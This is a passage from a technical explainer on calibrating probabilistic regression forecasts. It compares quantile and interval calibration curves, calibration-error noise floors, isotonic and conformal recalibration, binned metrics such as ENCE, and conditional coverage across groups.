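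| Standard deviation twice the true one | 0.5% | 50% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 22% | 69% | 96% | 75% |

When a model is overconfident, too many outcomes fall in both tails of its predicted distributions. Its calibration curve rises steeply at first, flattens in the middle and rises steeply again, so it lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident model's curve stays near the bottom of the plot at first, rises steeply through the middle and levels off near the top. Both curves cross the diagonal at the median.

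A biased mean moves the whole curve to one side. If the forecasts are too high, too many outcomes fall below every predicted quantile and the curve lies above the diagonal throughout. If they are too low, it lies below. Real curves usually mix these faults, and a crossing point away from the middle is a sign of bias on top of a wrong spread. (In plots that swap the axes, every shape flips across the diagonal.)

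### Quantile curves and interval curves

Many papers use the same name for a different curve. For each nominal level, they plot the coverage of the central interval, which for a level of 80% runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile. This curve lies below the diagonal everywhere if the model is overconfident and above it if the model is underconfident. It is simpler to read, but it doesn't show whether the outcomes outside an interval fall below or above it.

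An interval calibration curve can lie exactly on the diagonal even when the forecasts are biased. Suppose a share τ + 0.6τ(1−τ) of the PIT values is at most τ. The quantile curve then lies above the diagonal by 0.6τ(1−τ), which is 0.15 at the median and 0.10 on average. The forecasts are too high, since 65% of outcomes fall below the predicted median. But the coverage of a central interval is the height of the quantile curve at the upper quantile minus its height at the lower one, and the gap is the same at τ and 1−τ, so it cancels. At the 90% level, 7.85% of outcomes fall below the interval and 2.15% above it, which leaves exactly 90% inside. Coverage is also exact at every other level, so the interval curve follows the diagonal.

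The Gaussian forecaster with the high mean shows a milder version of the problem. Its 80% intervals cover 75% of outcomes, which looks like slight overconfidence. An analyst who saw only the interval curve would probably widen the intervals, which would correct the coverage but leave the bias.

The quantile curve does not have this problem, because a model with calibrated quantiles also has calibrated intervals. It is the better choice for checking a whole predictive distribution. The interval curve is reasonable if users will only see central intervals and don't care on which side the misses fall.

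### Putting a number on the gap

The mean absolute calibration error is the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal over the chosen levels. In the ten-day example, the distances at the five levels are 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, so the error is 0.10. Dheur and Ben Taieb call the same quantity the probabilistic calibration error (PCE). The miscalibration area is the area between the curve and the diagonal. According to the documentation of Uncertainty Toolbox's *metrics_calibration module*, the error and the area converge as the number of levels grows. For a quantile curve, the worst possible value is 0.5, which a model reaches when every outcome lies beyond the same end of its predicted distribution. Other authors square the distances, weight them or add them up without averaging.

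The calibration error differs greatly depending on whether the curve is for quantiles or for intervals. The following values are exact in the limit of infinitely many test points and levels.

| Model | Error of the quantile curve | Error of the interval curve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation half the true one | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation twice the true one | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mean too high by half a standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.04 |
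| PIT distribution τ + 0.6τ(1−τ) | 0.10 | 0 |

The biased Gaussian forecaster ranks worst of the four under the quantile version and close to the best under the interval version. Uncertainty Toolbox offers both versions and uses intervals by default, while Dheur and Ben Taieb use quantiles. A mean absolute calibration error of 0.05 in a paper therefore means little unless the reader knows which curve it was computed from.

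### What a perfect model scores

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a nonzero calibration error on a finite test set, just as it has nonzero absolute coverage gaps on small test blocks, because deviations above and below the diagonal don't cancel.

The size of the effect follows from three facts.

- At level τ the observed share is a proportion of n independent points, so its standard deviation is √(τ(1−τ)/n).
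- The average absolute value of a Gaussian deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
- The average of √(τ(1−τ)) over all levels is π/8, or about 0.39.

Multiplying these gives a perfect model an expected error of about 0.313/√n, which is 0.031 for 100 test points, 0.010 for 1,000 and 0.003 for 10,000. The error of 0.10 in the ten-day example is what a perfect model would average on ten points. A perfect model has the same expected error on the interval curve, because the coverage of an interval is also a proportion of n points.

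The error varies widely around this average from one test set to another. The gaps at neighbouring levels rise and fall together, so averaging over 100 levels removes much less noise than it would if the gaps were independent. The standard deviation of a perfect model's error is about 0.14/√n, and roughly one perfect model in twenty scores above 0.58/√n. With 100 test points, that threshold is 0.058, an error that some papers would report as a sign of miscalibration.

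Research on classifiers identified this problem earlier. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the upward bias of binned calibration errors is larger for better-calibrated models. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) explain the bias for clinical risk models. Taking the absolute value of an estimated gap folds the negative part of its sampling distribution onto the positive side. In their illustration, a point with a true gap of 0.010 has an expected absolute gap of 0.025, while a point with a true gap of 0.045 has an expected absolute gap of 0.047.

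Folding, or taking the absolute value of errors, makes calibration look worse in small groups. If a hospital checks a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients from a minority and 10,000 from the majority, the measured calibration error will be about ten times larger for the minority. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that this can distort judgements about fairness. The same problem affects comparisons between datasets of different sizes.

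They also propose corrections for this bias. Subtracting an estimate of the bias tends to remove too little where the bias is large, because the estimate is based on the observed gap, which is itself inflated. Their inversion method instead finds the true gap that would produce the observed one on average. For a quantile curve at the median with 100 test points, the standard error is 0.05, so the observed gap averages 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 even when the true gap is zero. The method corrects an observed gap of 0.06 to about 0.052, and any observed gap under 0.04 to zero. The version that scales the whole curve by one common factor removed the most bias in their simulations, but its average error was slightly larger where there was little bias to remove. They tested the method on models that predict probabilities, but it needs only a curve and its standard errors, so it should also work for regression.

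### Consistency bands and simulation tests

Evaluators should at least report the floor next to the error. A consistency band shows the same information on the plot by marking where a calibrated model's curve would usually lie with n test points. Gneiting and Resin build the band by repeatedly drawing n uniform random numbers in place of the PIT values. With 100 points, a 90% band runs from 0.42 to 0.58 at the median and from 0.05 to 0.15 at the 10% level.

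Those limits hold for one level at a time. Because a curve covers many levels, a perfectly calibrated model's curve leaves a pointwise 90% band somewhere much more than 10% of the time. Säilynoja and colleagues construct simultaneous bands, which contain the entire curve with the stated probability. For a 95% band, they simulate many uniform samples of size n, find for each the narrowest pointwise band that contains its whole curve, and use the band wide enough for 95% of the simulated curves. On large test sets even a simultaneous band is too thin to see, so they recommend subtracting the diagonal and plotting the difference. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) adopts their test. All these bands assume independent test points, as does the formula for the standard error of coverage.

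A simulation test gives a p-value for a model's calibration error. The evaluator draws n uniform random numbers, computes their calibration error, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of simulated errors at least as large as the model's. The result depends on the error measure. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal, and Säilynoja and colleagues note that it is relatively insensitive in the tails. With 1,000 test points, the KS test rejects at the 5% level when the largest gap exceeds 0.043. A model with 4% of outcomes below its 1% quantile has a gap of 0.03 there, so it passes if no gap elsewhere exceeds 0.043. The mean absolute calibration error is also insensitive to the tails, because they are a small part of the average. Anyone who depends on 99% intervals should check their coverage directly.

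### Are neural regression models calibrated?

Dheur and Ben Taieb described their 2023 study as the largest test of probabilistic calibration in neural regression to date. They tested three kinds of neural network on 57 tabular datasets. Two output mixtures of Gaussians, one trained with the log score and the other with the CRPS, and the third outputs quantiles. For each dataset, they averaged the PCE over five random splits and compared it with the simulated PCE of a perfectly calibrated model.

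That baseline is essential because the datasets differ widely in size. The smallest has 135 training examples, and a split of 65% for training and 10% for testing leaves it about 21 test points. A perfectly calibrated model would have an expected PCE of about 0.07 on that dataset, compared with 0.01 on the Power dataset, which has about 960 test points. Much of the difference in PCE between small and large datasets comes from folding, but without the baseline a reader would conclude that networks are worst calibrated on small datasets.

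The networks' PCE was high on many datasets, though it varied a lot. The significance test for the mixture network trained with the log score used 10,000 simulated averages for each dataset. The paper reports a p-value of zero for most datasets, meaning that the network's average PCE was above all 10,000 simulated ones. This contradicts its report that, at a threshold of 0.01 with Holm's correction for 57 tests, the null hypothesis of calibration is rejected for 11 datasets.

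The two statements can't both be right. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.01/57, or 0.000175, the next with 0.01/56, and so on until one fails. A p-value of zero passes every comparison, so if most datasets had one, at least 29 rejections would have survived. The more cautious convention of reporting 1/10,001 instead of zero gives about 0.0001, which also passes. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps 11 is the number of datasets without a rejection, but that is a guess. The study still supports the claim that these networks were miscalibrated on at least 11 of 57 common benchmarks, and possibly on most of them.

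The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 100 units, and newer models for tabular data have since given different results. *TabReliBench* compared 12 model configurations on 81 regression datasets in October 2026. Seven of them are tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables that predict on a new table without further training. The median KS statistics of these seven lie between 0.044 and 0.054. The medians of the five classical configurations range from 0.078 for a tuned neural network to 0.355 for gradient-boosted trees with default settings.

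The comparison between models is sound because all of them saw the same data, but it is harder to tell how far the foundation models are from perfect calibration. On n test points, a perfectly calibrated model's KS statistic averages about 0.87/√n, which is 0.012 on the benchmark's largest test sets of 5,000 points and 0.044 on a test set of 390. The benchmark's median combines test sets of these different sizes. Dheur and Ben Taieb reported a simulated baseline alongside their results, but the benchmark doesn't.

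Other results are less favourable to foundation models when training data is plentiful. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, a study of 39 datasets, the two variants of the foundation model TabPFN had average KS ranks of 4.4 to 4.6 with 50 training examples, among the best. With 5,000 or more examples, their ranks worsened to between 7 and 9, and a mixture density network trained on the dataset itself was usually the best calibrated, although the foundation models still led on proper scores. In a smaller comparison on five datasets in *TabPFN* (2025), the mean KS statistic was 0.031 for TabPFN and 0.052 for Gaussian process regression, but a single housing dataset accounts for much of that gap.

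### Isotonic recalibration

A calibration curve also shows how to correct a model's quantiles. If only 80% of outcomes fall below a model's 95% quantile, that quantile is really an 80% quantile, and we can relabel it as one. Kuleshov and colleagues turned this into a general method.

1. Compute the PIT values of a set of held-out calibration points.
2. Pair each PIT value with the share of PIT values that are no larger.
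3. Fit a non-decreasing function R to these pairs. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting non-decreasing function without assuming any particular shape.
4. For every new input, replace the predicted cumulative probability F(y) by R(F(y)).

As the amount of data grows, R approaches the true calibration curve and the new PIT values become evenly spread. In the example above, R is τ + 0.6τ(1−τ), which reaches 0.5 at τ = 0.36, so the recalibrated median is the old 36% quantile. For a forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the median moves from 20 to 19.3 °C, and the 90% interval changes from 16.7–23.3 °C to 16.3–22.5 °C.

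The pairs in step 2 already increase from left to right, so isotonic regression has nothing to smooth and passes through all of them. Dheur and Ben Taieb cite a proof that isotonic regression is therefore equivalent to using the empirical distribution of the PIT values directly. A recalibrated model's curve on its own calibration points is thus almost perfectly straight whether or not the model is calibrated on new data, so evaluating its calibration requires fresh test data.

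Kuleshov and colleagues recommend a separate calibration set, but in their experiments they fitted R on the training data and saw no significant overfitting. Recalibration lowered the test error in 14 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset. Dheur and Ben Taieb compared the two choices on their 57 datasets and found significantly better calibration with separate data. However, holding out data leaves less for training, and the models trained on all the data were sharper.

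Recalibration adds noise because the calibration set is finite. With m calibration points and n test points, a recalibrated model has an expected error of about 0.313 × √(1/n + 1/m). If m is 100, the expected error is about 0.03 even with a very large test set, so recalibrating a model whose true error is already 0.01 will usually make it worse. This may partly explain why conformal adjustment brought little benefit to the foundation models in *TabReliBench*, since most of them already had nearly the right coverage.

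### Recalibration as conformal prediction

Dheur and Ben Taieb proved that quantile recalibration is a special case of conformal prediction, in which the conformal score is the PIT value and the interval runs from minus infinity to an upper bound. With 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, conformal prediction again takes the 90th smallest score. If that PIT value is 0.94, the new upper bound is the model's original 94% quantile. Recalibration gives the same bound by finding the level at which the recalibration map R reaches 0.9.

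The two match exactly if R divides its counts by m+1 instead of m. Each recalibrated quantile then has the conformal guarantee, under the same conditions. Isotonic regression and smoother versions of R satisfy the guarantee only approximately. The authors suggest that the guarantee could explain why, in their experiments, methods applied after training had a significantly lower PCE than methods that add a calibration penalty during training.

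Recalibration improves calibration but can worsen the log score. When R is a step function, the recalibrated distribution puts all its probability on separate points, so its log score is infinite. Joining the steps with straight lines makes the log score finite but still much worse than before recalibration. A smooth R, built by kernel density estimation, worsened it less. Except for networks that output quantiles, recalibrated models also had a worse CRPS than models trained with a penalty, though the penalty's strength had been chosen to limit the loss in CRPS.

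*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) applies the smooth map during training. At each step, the network recalibrates its distributions on the current batch of data and minimises the log score of the result. A final recalibration on held-out data restores the approximate guarantee. On most of the same 57 datasets, this gave a better log score than recalibrating only after training, but it took nearly twice the computing time per batch.

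Every version of the method can only straighten the overall curve, because R is the same function for every input. The forecaster whose intervals are too narrow on noisy days and too wide on quiet ones already has a straight curve, so R leaves its intervals unchanged. Even standard deviations assigned at random can produce a straight curve.

Recalibration can also leave forecasts of the most important outcomes miscalibrated. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, found that ordinary recalibration did not reliably calibrate forecasts of extreme values on standard benchmarks or of negative prices on the electricity market. They divide the range of outcomes into regions, recalibrate the forecast within each one, and rescale the pieces so that the average predicted probability of each region matches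 how often outcomes land there. This substantially improved the forecasts of negative prices with negligible loss of accuracy. The method doesn't guarantee that the overall calibration curve is straight, and each region needs enough calibration points of its own, which are hardest to collect for extreme events.

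## Comparing predicted spread with actual errors

A calibration curve pools all test points, so it can be straight even when the predicted standard deviations are unrelated to the size of the errors. An evaluator can instead take the points where a model predicts a standard deviation of about 2 °C and check whether its errors there are typically about 2 °C. Repeating this across the range of predictions gives a second family of calibration tests. These tests need only a mean and a standard deviation for each point, so they also work for models that don't output a full distribution.

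### A straight curve from random numbers

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, showed how misleading pooling can be. They drew 50,000 inputs x between 0.1 and 1, and drew each outcome from a Gaussian with mean and standard deviation both equal to x. They trained a network to predict the outcome, but drew each point's predicted standard deviation at random, uniformly between 1 and 10. After isotonic recalibration using 6,000 separate points, the calibration curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal, although the predicted standard deviations were still unrelated to the true ones.

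The random standard deviations were mostly far too large, so the PIT values bunched around 0.5, and the recalibration map spread them out evenly. But the map is the same for every input, so with Gaussian forecasts it puts each recalibrated quantile a fixed number of predicted standard deviations from the mean. A point assigned a standard deviation of 10 therefore still gets an interval ten times as wide as a point assigned 1, and the intervals that are too wide offset the ones that are too narrow in the overall coverage.

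A second example in the paper shows that the fault lies in the definition of average calibration, not in the recalibration. The outcome is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster draws an unrelated number z from the same Gaussian and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on 0 with scale |z|. The ratio of two independent draws from this Gaussian follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, and so does the outcome divided by |z|. The PIT values are therefore perfectly even without any recalibration.

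### Gaps within bins

Levi and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of calibration. For every value σ, the points with predicted standard deviation σ should have a mean squared error of σ². Each value of σ usually occurs only once in a test set, so the evaluator has to group similar values.

1. Sort the test points by predicted standard deviation and divide them into bins.
2. In each bin, average the squared predicted standard deviations and take the square root. This is the root mean variance (RMV).
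3. Do the same with the errors to get the root mean squared error (RMSE).
4. Divide the absolute difference between RMV and RMSE by RMV, and average the result over the bins.

The final number is the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE). A reliability diagram plots RMSE against RMV, with one point per bin, and a calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. The uncertainty calibration error (UCE), from *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2020), uses the same bins without square roots or normalisation. It is the average over bins of the absolute difference between mean squared error and mean predicted variance, with each bin weighted by its share of the points.

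Here are eight temperature forecasts in two bins.

| Bin | Predicted standard deviations (°C) | Errors (°C) | RMV | RMSE | Normalised gap | Gap in variance (°C²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 2, −2, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 5, −3, 1, −1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 7.0 |

The ENCE is 0.37 and the UCE is 4.1 °C². The overconfident first bin contributes two thirds of the ENCE, while the underconfident second bin contributes 85% of the UCE because its variances are larger. In degrees Fahrenheit, the ENCE would be the same and the UCE would be 13.4 °F², so only the ENCE can be meaningfully averaged over datasets with different units.

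Normalising by the predicted spread makes the ENCE penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. If every predicted standard deviation is half the true one, the ENCE is 1, but if every one is twice the true one, it is 0.5. Underconfidence can never raise the ENCE above 1, whereas overconfidence can raise it without limit. Tuning a model for a low ENCE therefore favours standard deviations that are too large over ones that are too small.

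The results also depend on how the points are binned. Levi and colleagues put the same number of points in each bin, while others divide the range of standard deviations into equal widths. If a ninth forecast had a standard deviation of 20 °C, two equal-width bins would put the other eight forecasts in one bin and the ninth alone in the second. The ENCE would give that point half the weight, and the UCE would give it a ninth.

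Binning exposes the problem in the random-number experiment. The random standard deviations don't depend on the input, so the RMSE is about 0.61 in every bin (assuming the network's means are accurate) while the RMV rises from 1 to 10. Levi and colleagues and Laves and colleagues both recalibrate by multiplying all standard deviations by one factor. Levi and colleagues choose the factor that minimises the log score, which is about 0.19 here. After this rescaling, errors are still three times the predicted size where the predicted spread is smallest and a third of the predicted size where it is largest, giving an ENCE of about 0.5.

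Isotonic recalibration does much better when a model's uncertainty is already informative. The journal version of the same paper (2022) tested a detector that draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in road scenes. Across the four numbers that describe a box, the ENCE was 13% to 25% before recalibration, 5% to 8% after scaling by one factor, and 4% to 13% after isotonic recalibration. So the random-number experiment is a reason to distrust a straight curve as evidence, but not to avoid isotonic recalibration.

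### More bins, more error

ENCE is popular, and the benchmark by Wibbeke and colleagues recommends it, but its value also depends on the number of bins, which the evaluator chooses. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, found that on calibrated data ENCE grows with the square root of that number.

The reason is the folding effect that also gives perfect models a nonzero calibration error. Take a bin of k points with Gaussian errors and a correct standard deviation σ. Each squared error divided by σ² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the average over the bin has a standard deviation of √(2/k). Taking the square root halves small relative deviations, so the ratio of RMSE to σ has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2k). Multiplying by √(2/π) for the folding, as before, gives

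expected ENCE ≈ 1/√(πk) ≈ 0.56/√k.

If n test points are split into N equal bins, each bin holds k = n/N points, and a perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of 0.56 × √(N/n).

| Test points | 10 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.126 |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.040 |

A researcher with 1,000 test points can more than halve a good model's ENCE by using 10 bins instead of 50. The calibration curve has a much lower noise floor, because every test point contributes to it at every level.

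There is no agreed number of bins. Pernot reports that some papers use 10 to 15 and others far more. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, used 15 for all its methods. One rule for histograms sets the number of bins to √n, which is 32 bins for 1,000 points and 100 for 10,000. Under this rule, that tenfold increase in data lowers a perfect model's expected ENCE only from 0.10 to 0.056. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a similar result for another binned calibration error, whose bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample size.

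The number of bins matters much less when a model is badly calibrated. If the RMSE is above the RMV in every bin, taking absolute values changes nothing, and the average gap is the true gap. In Pernot's simulations, the ENCE of a clearly miscalibrated model stayed almost constant when there were few bins and rose only once the bins became noisy. The ENCE is therefore fairly reliable for showing that an uncalibrated model is bad, but unreliable for measuring how good a recalibrated one is. This is a problem because papers often report it both before and after recalibration.

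Pernot's remedy is to compute the ENCE for many different numbers of bins, N, plot it against √N, and take the intercept of a straight-line fit. For a calibrated model, the confidence interval of the intercept should include zero. He applied this to 13,885 predictions of molecular energies for which the original study had reported a "low ENCE" of about 5% with 15 bins. The intercept was about 2%, a small miscalibration but significantly different from zero. For two materials datasets that had already been recalibrated, the intercepts were 6% and 7%.

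The intercept is better for detecting miscalibration than for measuring its size. Suppose all predicted standard deviations are 5% too large, with Gaussian errors and 5,000 test points. A line fitted to the expected ENCE at 16 to 144 bins has an intercept of about 0.025, half the true gap, because noise in small bins masks part of the gap.

### z-scores and the normalised squared error

Another check is to divide each error by its own predicted standard deviation. An error of 3 °C with a predicted standard deviation of 2 °C has a z-score of 1.5. If the model is unbiased and its standard deviations are right, the z-scores have a variance of 1. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, recommends this check when a model gives only a standard deviation, because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The mean squared z-score (ZMS)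 should also be 1, and it also detects bias. Its square root is the factor by which Levi and colleagues would scale a Gaussian model's standard deviations.

Engineers who track aircraft or estimate a robot's position have used the same quantity for decades, under the name normalised estimation error squared (NEES). When the position has several coordinates, they divide by the predicted covariance matrix instead of a single variance. The average NEES divided by the number of coordinates should be 1, and if the errors are Gaussian, a chi-square test shows whether it is too far from 1.

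Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck, in *Weaknesses of the ANEES and New Calibration Measures for Multivariate Predictions*, give two ways this average can be 1 for a bad model. A forecast with a normalised squared error of 0.01, which is far too cautious, and another with 1.99, which is overconfident, average exactly 1. A forecast whose mean is off by three true standard deviations also scores 1 on average if its predicted variance is ten times the true variance, because the squared bias is nine times the true variance and the outcome's own variance adds one more. Evaluators should therefore report the mean error next to any of these statistics.

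The cancellation also occurs with the forecaster from earlier sections who is overconfident on noisy days and too cautious on quiet ones. Its predicted standard deviations are 0.79 and 0.40, while the true ones are 1 and 0.25. The mean squared z-score is 1.6 on noisy days and 0.4 on quiet days. These average to 1, so this forecaster also passes the z-score test. Binning by predicted standard deviation separates the two kinds of day and gives an ENCE of 0.32.

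The z-variance error (ZVE) from Pernot's 2023 paper takes the logarithm of the variance of the z-scores in each bin, averages the absolute values of these logarithms, and exponentiates the average. A perfect score is 1. A bin with a variance of 2 counts as much as one with a variance of 0.5, which removes the asymmetry of the ENCE. But like the ENCE, the ZVE takes absolute values of noisy quantities, so it also grows with the number of bins.

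Walker and colleagues also found in their experiments that neither the UCE nor the ENCE reached zero for a perfect estimate. For the 40 points per bin they used, the formula above gives an expected ENCE of 0.09. They also extended the UCE to predictions with several coordinates, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) extends the ENCE in a similar way.

### Heavy tails

An evaluator could solve most of these problems by subtracting the floor or testing against it, but the formula for the expected ENCE assumes Gaussian errors, and real errors are rarely Gaussian. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, simulated calibrated datasets with Gaussian errors and again found 0.56 × √(N/n), whatever the spread of the predicted standard deviations. He then used a Student's t-distribution with six degrees of freedom,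 which has the same variance but produces more very large errors. The expected ENCE rose by about 40%, to 0.004 + 0.78 × √(N/n). A few large errors make a bin's mean squared error noisier, which widens the gaps even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

The same paper examined nine published datasets from chemistry and materials science, and the z-scores were clearly non-Gaussian in eight of them. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the shape of the error distribution, and the verdict can depend on the guess. One dataset of 2,040 predictions had an ENCE of 0.097, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.074 to 0.101. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.058 with Gaussian errors, outside the interval, and 0.083 with the t-distribution, inside it. So the model fails under one assumption and passes under the other. (The Gaussian verdict is probably the right one here, since this was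 the one dataset with nearly Gaussian z-scores. A version of the intercept test, which needs no assumed distribution, rejected calibration for all nine.)

Heavy tails in the predicted standard deviations also cause problems, because a few huge predicted variances can dominate the mean variance. Similarly, a few huge errors can dominate the mean squared error. In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024), Pernot found that comparing these two averages over a whole test set was unreliable for many published datasets, while the mean squared z-score was less sensitive to heavy tails. Binning helps by grouping similar predictions, but heavy tails can still distort the results in the extreme bins. In the molecular energy data, a few large errors among the most uncertain predictions inflated the ENCE when there were fewer than about 20 bins, but had no noticeable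 effect on the ZVE.

Pernot concludes that simulated baselines can't validate the ENCE unless the shape of the error distribution is known, and that researchers should compare ENCE values only between datasets of the same size with the same binning. Matching size and binning isn't quite enough, because two models tested on the same data can have error distributions with different tails.

He prefers confidence curves for validation. The evaluator removes the points with the largest predicted standard deviations, a few percent at a time, and plots the RMSE of the points that remain. If the predicted uncertainty is informative, the curve falls steadily. The evaluator then compares it with a reference curve for simulated errors drawn using the predicted standard deviations. For the RMSE, this reference curve doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution.

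### A constant standard deviation

A model that predicts the same standard deviation everywhere can pass all the binned tests. If its overall RMSE is 3 °C and it always predicts 3 °C, then each bin is an arbitrary subset of the points, the RMSE in each is close to 3 °C, and the ENCE approaches zero as the test set grows. The model satisfies the definition of Levi and colleagues exactly, because that definition only distinguishes points by their predicted standard deviation, which here is the same for all of them. Its RMSE may still be 1 °C in summer and 4 °C in winter.

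Levi and colleagues therefore also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations divided by their mean. It is zero when every predicted standard deviation is the same, and was between 0.26 and 0.40 for their object detector. They write that it should ideally be high, but a high value alone doesn't show that the predictions are good. The random numbers between 1 and 10 have a coefficient of variation of 0.47, more than any output of the detector. If the noise is the same everywhere, the correct value is zero.

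Combining the ENCE and the coefficient of variation into one score makes this problem worse. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021) proposed the LENCE, the logarithm of the ENCE plus one over the coefficient of variation. Lower is better. On a weather dataset, an ensemble of decision-tree models scored 1.30 and a single model 1.68. The ensemble also had the lower ENCE, 1.08 against 3.55, so the ranking is reasonable in this case. But on data with constant noise, a model that predicts exactly the right standard deviation has an infinite LENCE, while one that adds random variation to it gets a finite score.

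A coefficient of variation close to zero is a warning that a low ENCE shows little more than that the overall error size is right. In that case, the evaluator has to group the points by something other than the predicted standard deviation. Pernot suggests the predicted value, and one can also use the inputs.

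## Coverage for particular inputs and groups

Coverage can be correct overall but differ widely between groups of inputs, as it did for the noisy and quiet days in earlier sections. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this. Suppose a model's temperature errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in summer and 2 °C in winter, and half the test days fall in each season. Split conformal prediction with the absolute error as its score gives every day an interval of the same width, about ±2.6 °C around the prediction. These intervals contain 99% of summer outcomes and 81% of winter outcomes, so overall coverage is 90%. Covering 90% of outcomes in each season would take intervals of ±1.6 °C in summer and ±3.3 °C in winter.

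Marginal coverage is the rate at which intervals contain the outcome across all cases, and conditional coverage is the rate at one input or within one group. The two can differ substantially on real data. In *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, Boruah (2026) predicted the critical temperature of 21,263 superconductors, and split conformal intervals covered 90.1% of the test outcomes. Within four groups of materials sorted by predicted temperature, coverage was 99.9%, 98.6%, 77.8% and 84.1%.

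### Why no method can guarantee it

Ideally, an interval would contain the outcome with probability at least 1−α at every input, whatever the distribution of the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier proofs that no useful method can guarantee this.

A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every exact input, for any data distribution, has to allow for surprises where it has no data. Around one exact combination of pressure, humidity and wind, there is a region so small that it contains one day in a million. A method trained on 1,000 days has a 99.9% chance of having seen no day from that region. In a second world that is identical except that the temperature in the region is always 500 °C, the training data would usually look the same, so the method would usually give the same interval. The guarantee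 must hold in the second world too, so in both worlds the interval at that input has to include 500 °C for about 90% of training sets. The same argument applies to every other temperature, so the expected width is infinite. A method could meet the guarantee by reporting the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, but that would tell users nothing about the temperature.

Researchers can escape this result by assuming that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. Barber and colleagues instead tried a weaker requirement, that coverage be right only within groups that contain at least a share δ of all inputs. A method can meet this requirement trivially by using wider intervals. If its intervals miss only 0.5% of all outcomes, a group with 10% of the inputs has at least 95% coverage, even if every miss falls in that group. They prove that no method with this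 guarantee can do much better. For Gaussian noise of constant size, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

A guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance is much easier to achieve. Mondrian conformal prediction provides one by running split conformal prediction separately in each group. In Boruah's four groups of superconductors, it gave coverage between 89.9% and 90.4%. But the guarantee doesn't extend to smaller subgroups. When Boruah split each group in two, coverage in the worst of the eight subgroups fell short of the target by 8.5 percentage points more than chance would explain.

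Marginal coverage limits how bad conditional coverage can be. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives such limits without assumptions about the data. If marginal coverage is 90%, for example, at most a fifth of inputs can have coverage below 50%.

### Calibration notions in order of strength

The same question arises for whole predictive distributions, and Zhao and colleagues arrange the possible answers from strongest to weakest.

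- Individual calibration requires evenly spread PIT values at every input. For a model without randomness, this means predicting the true distribution.
- Adversarial group calibration requires them in every group of inputs above a certain size.
- Group calibration requires them in groups named in advance.
- Average calibration requires them only over all inputs together.

Each notion implies the ones below it. Auto-calibration, which Resin and colleagues place at the top of their own hierarchy, conditions on the forecast instead of the inputs. Individual calibration implies auto-calibration, which implies average calibration. But auto-calibration and group calibration don't imply each other, as the example of noisy and quiet days shows. The table assumes that noisy days are equally common on weekdays and weekends.

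| Forecast | Average | Weekdays and weekends | Noisy and quiet days | Auto-calibration | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Overall distribution, every day | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Too narrow on noisy days, too wide on quiet ones | yes | yes | no | no | no |

A claim of group calibration therefore says little unless the reader knows which groups the evaluator checked.

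### The worst group by chance

The most direct test is to measure coverage in chosen groups, such as seasons or age bands, and report the average gap or the worst group. The groups must depend only on the inputs. Some evaluators group by the observed outcome, which produces low coverage in groups of extreme outcomes because even perfect intervals miss the most extreme ones.

Each group has fewer points than the full test set, so its measured coverage is noisier, and reporting the worst group tends to select one whose measured coverage is low by chance. Suppose a method has a true coverage of exactly 90% in every group, and the evaluator divides 1,000 test points equally among the groups. The worst group's measured coverage will still be below 90% on average, and the binomial distribution gives its expected value.

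| Number of groups | Points per group | Expected coverage of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 88.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 85.2% |
| 20 | 50 | 81.5% |
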